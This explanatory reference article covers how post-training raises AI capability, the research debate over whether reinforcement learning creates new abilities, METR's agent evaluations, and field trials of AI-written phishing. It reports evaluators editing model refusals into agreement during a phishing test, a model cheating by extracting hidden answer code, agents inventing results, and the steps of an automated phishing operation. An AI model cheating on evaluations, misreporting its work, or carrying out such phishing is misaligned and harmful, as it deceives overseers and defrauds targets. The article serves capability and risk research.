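# General and narrow dangerous capabilities created by post-training

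## What post-training adds to a model

Post-training is everything people do to an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its first large training run to change what it can do. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and write answers one token at a time. The first training run, called pre-training, uses a very large body of data and is the most expensive stage. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power, or compute, used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

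Some post-training changes the model itself. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Other post-training changes only the wording of the model's instructions, the tools it can call, or the software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, keep notes and act in repeated steps. A model that uses tools and scaffolding to pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent.

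Post-training matters for safety because it can make a model more capable after its developer has tested it. Much of it is also cheap, so although few organisations can afford to pre-train a leading model, far more can improve an existing one.

### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues call each such change a post-training enhancement and sort the examples they reviewed into five kinds.

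- Tools: developers teach a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser. Toolformer, a small model of 2023, learned through fine-tuning when to call on five such tools.
- Prompting: the user changes the text that goes into the model. A few solved examples often help, and so does "chain of thought", which means getting the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers.
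- Scaffolding: a program organises the flow of work between copies of the model. AutoGPT, for instance, had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out.
- Choosing among solutions: the model writes many answers and some procedure picks one. The procedure can be a simple majority vote or a second model, a verifier, that rates each candidate.
- Better data: developers improve what the model sees in fine-tuning, for example by cleaning scientific papers so that the formulas survive, or by having a stronger model write out explanations for a weaker one to imitate.

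The kinds overlap, and most agents combine prompting, scaffolding and tools.

### General and narrow gains

An enhancement can make a model more dangerous by improving it at nearly everything, including harmful tasks. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a general agent that, in a 2023 test, looked up a person online and drafted a phishing email to them. An enhancement can also add ability in one hazardous field, and their example is GPT-4 connected to a chemistry robot. The rest of this reference calls the first kind of improvement general gains and the second narrow gains.

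General and narrow gains differ in degree. Chain of thought helps most with mathematics and reasoning but also improves other work, and agent scaffolding strengthens planning and error correction, which are useful in almost any task. A calculator helps only with arithmetic. But a method that produces a narrow gain can have wider uses. The procedure that trained Toolformer to use a calculator would also work for other tools, and developers could train a verifier for laboratory instructions much as they train one for mathematics. A narrow gain in a harmless field is therefore some evidence that a similar gain is achievable in a hazardous one.

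### Measuring a gain in compute

Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress. To compare enhancements across tests, Davidson and colleagues ask how much more pre-training would have done the same job. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, apply the enhancement and record its score. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need for that score. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is

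CEG = C′ / C

In one of their cases, researchers changed how they trained a verifier that chose among candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Human graders marked every step of the reasoning, whereas previously a program had checked only the final answer. The score rose by about 8 points. Under the older method, a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one (72% against 52%). If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points corresponds to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. By this estimate, marking the steps improved the score on this test as much as an eightfold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took around 0.001% of the compute used in pre-training, but the graders had to label some 800,000 steps.

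For most enhancements, the published data did not support even a rough curve like this one, so Davidson and colleagues gave only lower bounds. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model with about 20 times its training compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so its CEG on those tests is above 20. It showed no significant improvement in translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

| Enhancement | Estimated CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
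|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (five tools) | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | above 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | above 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS agent (searches over possible actions) | above 10 on short programming tasks | none | about 80 |
| Verifier rating 100 solutions | above 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
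| InstructGPT (trained to follow instructions) | above 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

These estimates are from 2023 and are now dated. They cover models of GPT-4's generation and earlier, so they don't account for the large RL runs behind later reasoning models. One technique in the survey resembles those runs on a small scale. A model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked.

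These estimates were uncertain even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and drew on papers whose authors had reason to pick tests that favored their methods. The estimate for chain of thought was inflated because the large comparison model had received too little training for its size, and newer models gave much smaller gains. A very high compute-equivalent gain (CEG) may also mean only that extra pre-training does little to improve results on that test. Davidson and colleagues' straight-line method gives a CEG of 1,200,000 for one combination of cleaned data and majority voting, and they regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

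CEG usually can't be calculated for agents. It can be for LATS because a bare model can also write short programs. GPT-3.5 inside the LATS scaffold outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, though GPT-4 had taken perhaps ten times the training compute. But a bare model only turns text into text, and no amount of pre-training lets it move liquid between test tubes. For a laboratory agent there is therefore no C′ to put into the fraction, so CEG gives no figure for the chemistry robot, one of the two cases Davidson and colleagues chose to illustrate the danger.

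### Ability and willingness

"Created by post-training" can mean three things. Suppose a modified model correctly answers a hazardous biology question that the original model did not. The modification may have given the model a new ability, meaning knowledge or a skill that it lacked. It may instead have made reliable something the original could do only occasionally or under the right prompt. Bringing out such performance is called elicitation, and evaluators do it deliberately to find out the most a model can do. Or the original may have been able to answer but declined because its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. Removing the refusals changes the model's willingness, meaning how readily it attempts what a user asks, but not its ability.

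InstructGPT shows that post-training can increase a model's willingness to follow instructions far more than its ability to do tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training on human demonstrations and preferences improved its instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but its scores on many standard language tests did not improve. They add that the instruction-following score overstates the method's benefit because it measures human approval, which the training directly targeted.

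The source of the danger differs across the three meanings. If the ability is new, it came from the person who modified the model and the data or tools they brought. If they only removed refusals, the developer's released model already had the ability, and a test that got past the refusals could have found it beforehand. Elicited ability falls between these two cases, and there is dispute over how much of a modern model's skill is elicited.

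### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

The dispute concerns RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by comparing them with the known result of a mathematics problem or by running code against a set of tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method, unlike the RL behind InstructGPT, needs no human ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why RL became central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

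In the most common version, known as GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and a checker gives each answer a reward R of 1 or 0. Each answer then receives a weight

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem teaches the model nothing. This is the theoretical ground for doubting that RL creates ability, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out: the method can reinforce only what the model already produces from time to time.

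Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this doubt in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave RL-trained models and their base models (the same models before RL) many attempts at the same problems, and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, pass@k measures reliability. With hundreds, it indicates how many of the problems the model can solve at all. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In one training run, pass@1 on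 the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written out by a stronger one, raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so their conclusion about RL does not extend to all post-training. They also left open whether far longer RL runs, better exploration or training on many-step tasks in an environment would change the result.

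Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the most direct reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, which challenged the use of pass@k. A base model that tries a mathematics problem a thousand times can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and pass@k counts that as a success. They had another model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this stricter measure, the RL-trained model led at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a hard American school competition. The difference was less apparent on two easier problem sets.

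Wen and colleagues also argue that rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. Let p be the chance that the model reasons soundly, α the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance of a right answer after flawed reasoning. The average GRPO weight is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning. As long as α is larger than β, training pushes towards sound reasoning, even though the checker grades only the answer. The argument explains how p rises once it is above zero. If a model never reasons soundly about a problem, training has no sound reasoning to reinforce. To that extent, the argument fits both Yue and colleagues' account and that of their critics.

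Lucky guesses cannot be the whole explanation either. Yue and colleagues checked correct answers to the hardest problems by hand. On one set of school mathematics, the base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. Those samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where guesses rarely pass a full set of tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite other work in which an RL-trained model stayed ahead on a programming benchmark as the number of attempts increased.

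Researchers also disagree about what counts as a new ability. On a ten-step problem, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds on about 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds on about 60%. The second model can't do any single step that the first couldn't, but someone who needs the whole problem solved would notice the change. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that such a change is a new ability, because when RL strengthens sub-tasks that a model can already solve, it builds chains of reasoning that the base model did not have.

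Experiments on combining skills give this some support. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle that involves using arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target number. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations absent from training, though they still failed on some lopsided arrangements. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems made by joining two others reached 69.39% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.27% after RL on ordinary problems.

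In other experiments, RL improved how models used the methods they already had but produced few or no new ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman controlled which methods a small model knew before RL. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols, so that the model could not rely on school mathematics, and taught it to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or both. After RL on harder problems, the model that knew only the forwards method levelled off at about 60%, and the one that knew only the backwards method at about 50%. The model that knew both reached at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method suited which problem. No run produced a method that the researchers had not taught. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of how far mathematical skill carries over to new problems, RL improved the skills it trained but left accuracy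 near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the best reconciliation so far. The researchers pre-trained a very small model, with 100 million parameters, on artificial problems of two to ten arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what it had seen. On problems of that length, RL made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but not more likely to succeed within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the researchers applied RL to problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pre-training range, the model solved problems that it had previously failed in all 128 attempts, with gains of up to 42 points. Training on problems that were much too hard did not produce such gains. On this evidence, RL does extend a model's ability when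 the training problems are slightly harder than those it can already solve, and the two camps had reached different results because their problems differed in how far they were from that level.

The argument was still open in October 2026, when Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how little of a model's output RL needs to change in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Their RL-trained model solved 19.32% of AIME problems on one attempt, and its base model solved 10.00%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The base model had most of what it needed to solve the problems, but it did not make the decisive choices unaided,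 and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce those choices.

Elicited ability therefore matters no less than new ability when judging danger. A base model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is useful to someone who can easily check 200 results, such as programs that either run or don't. It is of little use when each attempt takes weeks or a failed attempt does harm. In those cases, most of a model's practical usefulness may come from the reliability that RL adds. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the much larger RL runs at the leading companies.

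### Transfer from one field to another

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that RL with verifiable rewards works only where a program can check the answer, which in practice means fields such as mathematics and competitive programming. If skill gained in these fields spreads to others, the gain is general, and RL on mathematics could improve hazardous abilities that nobody trained. Otherwise, the gain is narrow and mostly harmless.

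Recent results suggest that transfer is uneven. Wen and colleagues studied a model whose RL training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between fields, but Minerva's answers also take a freer form, so the format may account for some of the failure.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the mismatch directly by setting the same arithmetic in different stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. RL included both a familiar setting and a rare one. When the rare setting had made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. When simple two-step examples from that setting had made up 1%, they were enough for the model to learn during RL to solve problems of up to twenty steps there.

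Within a field, what a model learns depends on whether it trains on skills together or separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills involved, whereas practice on separate skills may not be enough for the combination. Similarly, in the *OMEGA* experiments, models that had learned two mathematical skills well often gained nothing on problems that needed both. The same asymmetry probably holds for agents, since linking tool calls so that each result decides the next step is harder than making a single call. If so, training a model on long, many-step tasks would give it more general skill than training it on isolated exercises.

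All of these experiments concern closely related kinds of problem, so they do not show whether RL on mathematics makes a model better at chemistry or at breaking into computers. The result on rare settings suggests that the answer depends partly on pre-training. A model may carry reasoning skill into a hazardous field only if its pre-training data included at least a little about that field. The 1% threshold comes from a tiny model and artificial stories, and there is no reason to expect the same figure to hold for a model trained on much of the internet.

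## METR's 2023 test of a general agent on phishing

Davidson and colleagues illustrated general gains with an agent from a test by METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave twelve tasks to agents built from GPT-4 and from Anthropic's Claude. One of the tasks was phishing, which means sending someone a deceptive message to get a password or other secret from them.

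METR was mainly interested in what it calls autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with this ability could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and switch strategies when one failed. METR chose twelve tasks that it thought such an agent could mostly solve, and rated phishing among the hardest.

### The agents and their overseers

The researchers built four agents from three models: the released version of GPT-4, a pre-release version of it, and Claude. In each agent, a scaffolding program sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model could write out its thoughts before naming an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carried out the action, added the thought, action and result to the text, and sent it all back to the model for the next step. All four agents could run commands, and three could also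 browse the web and delegate sub-tasks to new copies of the model, which had no memory of the earlier work.

Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. A person judged whether the agent had completed the task fully, partly or not at all. The easiest task was to find a password in a computer's files. Other tasks included counting the dogs in a picture, setting up a Bitcoin wallet and fine-tuning a small language model to handle longer texts.

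Human overseers watched the runs and checked actions that could affect the outside world. In the phishing task, they were to intercept the agent's emails and reply as the target, a real student who had agreed to take part. When a model refused a request, the overseers edited its answer into an agreement, without adding any information about the task, and let it continue. The test therefore measured what the agents could do if they did not refuse. In the phishing run, the overseers made ten such edits, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions.

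### The phishing run

The agent's goal was to obtain the student's university login details, and the researchers gave it an email account and a debit card. The run they describe in detail used the released GPT-4 with delegation. In that run, the agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen sub-tasks, with almost no human intervention.

The agent began by delegating research on the target, but its instructions did not mention the student's university, and the research identified the wrong person, who had the same name. The agent then drafted an email based on that person's interests. It also tried to imitate the university's login page, but the copy was so unconvincing that the run would have counted as only a partial completion even if everything else had worked. Finally, it looked for a company to host the page. It gave up on the first company after encountering a security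 check, and on the second company's site it kept clicking the wrong element until the run ended.

The other agents got no further. One narrated the steps without performing them, another got stuck searching for the university's logo, and another guessed an email address and never set up a page. No agent completed the task. The run also did not test whether a person would have believed the message, which researchers measured in later experiments with human participants.

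### Failures that any long task would expose

Almost nothing that stopped the phishing run was specific to phishing. At least one agent completed each of four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, most of which were harmless. Browsing loops also ended attempts to identify a company's new employees and to fine-tune the small language model. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in some kind of loop.

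The other faults also recurred across tasks. Agents left out essential information when they delegated, invented results, and blamed their login details for problems that had other causes. When the Claude agent was asked to make its own scaffolding program restart automatically, it issued a command that would have shut down the real program if it had been running on the machine.

Small differences in reliability compound, as in the ten-step problem above, and these tasks ran to a hundred steps or more. An agent that makes a fatal error on 5% of its steps completes a hundred-step task only 0.6% of the time. If it notices and repairs four in five of those errors, its chance rises to about 37%. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, but better error recovery alone can make an agent that almost always fails succeed often. The same improvement would help an agent set up a company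 website or a fraudulent one, so it could get better at phishing without being trained on it.

Kinniment and colleagues saw a possible example of this in their own results. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful than the pre-release version, completed a few more of the tasks. Fine-tuning may not explain the difference, because the pre-release agent also had a much shorter context window, so it could take in less text at once. They still expected fine-tuning to produce substantially more competent agents even when it was not aimed at autonomous replication, and they warned that their results set no upper limit on what others could build from the same models.

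### How much post-training added in 2024

In March 2024, METR measured gains of this kind directly. Its suggested procedure for testing models includes a safety margin for improvements made after the test, and the experiment was a first attempt to estimate how large those improvements could be. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service, answering difficult science questions with a web browser and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents.

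The base model of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added better prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a reward model, which is a kind of verifier, trained on 8,947 human ratings. At every step, GPT-4 proposed eight actions and the agent took the one that the reward model scored highest. With all these additions, the agent completed 38% of the tasks.

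OpenAI's post-training thus raised the success rate about sixfold. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, when METR put each into its best agent. METR's own additions produced a much smaller gain, from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant because each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points. Scaffolding could even lower performance, as AutoGPT and another open-source agent did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

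These results are good evidence that a test of a base model can badly underestimate what an agent made from it could do. They are weaker evidence that outsiders with modest resources will struggle to improve a model that its developer has already trained well for such work. METR called its results inconclusive and expected that there was substantial room for improvement.

Some features of the experiment probably exaggerated the gains. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts might have brought out some of the ability attributed here to OpenAI's training. METR also kept some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at part of them, which favours tasks where agents of that period differ in performance.

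Other features of the test probably made the gains look too small. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service, which allowed training on examples but not RL, and METR did not train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. Anyone with full access to a model, such as its developer, can train it much more extensively, as OpenAI later did with its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download. The tasks were also a poor sample of dangerous work. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the tasks by weight, and hacking exercises made up 2%. METR thought hazardous skills might have more room for easy improvement, because they may be less similar to the tasks OpenAI had already trained for.

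### Time horizons

METR now tracks the progress of general agents by their time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

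To find it, METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. If β is 1, for instance, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

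The rise since GPT-4 is steep. The table combines values that METR (2026) published in January with later ones for two Anthropic models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last row comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
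|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | not reliably measurable |

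In METR's January analysis, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and adapting to mistakes. The agents of 2023 failed because they lacked these abilities, which supports the view that general progress would remove the obstacles in the phishing run.

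Time horizons do not show how much of this progress came from post-training, because they compare finished agents that differ in pre-training, post-training and scaffolding. METR got some evidence about scaffolding when it moved to new testing software, which changed the scaffold. On the same set of older tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These changes are small compared with the differences between generations of models, as were the effects of METR's own additions in 2024. However, neither comparison involved a scaffold made for one hazardous task.

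### What a horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

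The human times come from skilled people who were new to the project, as a freelancer might be. Someone who already knew the work would often be much faster. A task's length also has to come from steps that depend on one another, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks.

Values above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that the best agents fail. To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it cannot. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. "At least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview therefore means that the model reached the upper end of what the tasks could measure.

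The scale also has weaknesses for shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon is at the bottom of that range, so the first part of the rise since 2023 looks more impressive than it was.

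The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

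### Newer models and less orderly work

Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

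METR published a larger update in November 2026. As part of it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence about AI research in particular. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. The models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same account credits RL with much of the progress in programming and mathematics.

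This unevenness makes it hard to say how well a current agent would do on the phishing task. METR's time-horizon tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas the 2023 agent failed largely at finding the right person and getting through websites. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the measure to other fields, including using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most of METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they seldom require dealing with other people.

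Records from inside AI companies suggest more modest abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in a November update, estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which these agents succeed half the time is therefore much closer to two hours than to sixteen. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

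The gap is wider at 80% reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the difference comes from the people used for comparison, since a company's own researchers know their projects and METR's testers did not. Naam accepts that this could account for up to a factor of ten, and he had to adjust OpenAI's figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of messy work unaided. OpenAI's figures do show that success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

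## Automated phishing tried on people

METR's 2023 test ended before anyone could respond to the agent's email, but researchers have since sent AI-written phishing messages to thousands of people.

### A trial with four kinds of email

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested an automated system on 101 people. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person or small group. The researchers recruited volunteers through university email groups and flyers on and around campuses, and offered a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that their clicks had been recorded.

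The system combined two commercial models, and the researchers fine-tuned neither of them for phishing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with scaffolding for web search and browsing, looked up each person and wrote a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email, which the system sent. The link in the email led to a harmless survey.

The researchers divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25.

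| Group | Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | an adapted spam message mentioning a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | one invitation to join research projects, the same for everyone | 54% |
| Fully automated | a different email for each person | 54% |
| Automated with human help | as above, but a person could correct the profile or the text | 56% |

The automated emails clearly got more clicks than the spam message, about 14 compared with 3. The evidence that they matched the experts' emails is weaker, because with groups this small, equal percentages could hide a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The two kinds of email also differed in content, since the experts wrote a single text that suited students and researchers in general, while the system wrote about each person's own work. In the survey, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups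 said that this personal detail made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group, but it did not lead to more clicks.

The system's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers, and it profiled the wrong person for 4%. Unlike METR's agent, it started with each person's affiliation and field, which made the search much easier.

Some of the progress since 2023 was in how well AI models write phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails from GPT-4 with emails based on human-designed rules. According to Heiding and colleagues, studies from that year found that AI models needed human help to match experts. A year later, human help barely changed the click rate, and the researchers judged that 71% of the AI emails needed no edits. The researchers had not trained the models for phishing, so this was a gain in general capability.

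### From a click to a loss

A click shows that someone found the message plausible enough to follow the link. The person might still have closed the page without typing a password, and a password does not always give an attacker access to an account or money. The volunteers had also agreed to receive emails, and many worked or studied at universities, where an invitation to join a research project is not unusual.

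*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger field study that recorded whether people entered data after clicking a phishing link. The researchers worked with a university's security team to test 9,129 employees, including student workers. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, and each employee received one of the six. Employees who clicked the link and entered data then saw a warning page explaining that it was a test.

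| Pretext | Clicked: human-written | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: human-written | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The pretext affected click rates far more than whether GPT-4 or the professional wrote the email. Employees were over four times as likely to click on a supervisor's request as on a job offer, while GPT-4 clearly outperformed the professional only with the eclipse email. About 44% of those who clicked then entered data. The emails bypassed the university's filters and seemed to come from inside the organisation, as if an attacker had already taken over an account. The results therefore measure how persuasive the messages were once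 they arrived from a trusted address.

The click rate was much lower in a trial with older people than in the 2024 trial. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California for a study about emails. Each received one to three AI-written messages. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of participants, or about 4.5% when measured against the 268 emails sent. Knowing that they were in a study may have made them more cautious. The trial had no younger group and no human-written emails, so it can't show whether older people are more vulnerable or whether AI made the messages more effective.

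The best evidence on whether personal details make phishing more effective comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026), an experiment with 7,700 participants. The system started from an email address and collected personal information to use in the message. According to a summary by the security firm Phishing Tackle, personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. The study compared them with generic emails, so it doesn't show how they would compare with emails written by a skilled person who had researched each target.

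Other researchers asked people to rate emails instead of recording how they responded to them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they seemed, with a correlation of −0.49. However, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that a wrong or unusual detail can expose the deception, which makes accurate research more valuable to an attacker.

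### Which steps need an agent

Some steps in a phishing operation need only fluent writing, while others need an agent's tools and scaffolding.

- Finding targets: a ready-made list of addresses requires no AI. Choosing the most valuable people on it takes research. In these trials, the researchers chose the participants themselves.
- Research: a model needs search tools and scaffolding to find out what a particular person is working on. The system in the 2024 trial usually read two to five sources before it stopped.
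- Writing: fluent writing is enough. GPT-4 matched a professional in the university study without researching anyone.
- Building a website: an attacker who can't program needs an agent that creates files, runs them and corrects errors.
- Sending: ordinary bulk email software can do this. Spam filters are the main obstacle.
- Following up: a model can write a convincing reply, but keeping up many conversations for weeks requires scaffolding that stores what each person has said. None of these trials tested this step.

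Post-training for agents therefore matters most for researching targets, building websites and following up. Companies develop the same skills for legitimate work such as market research, programming and customer service.

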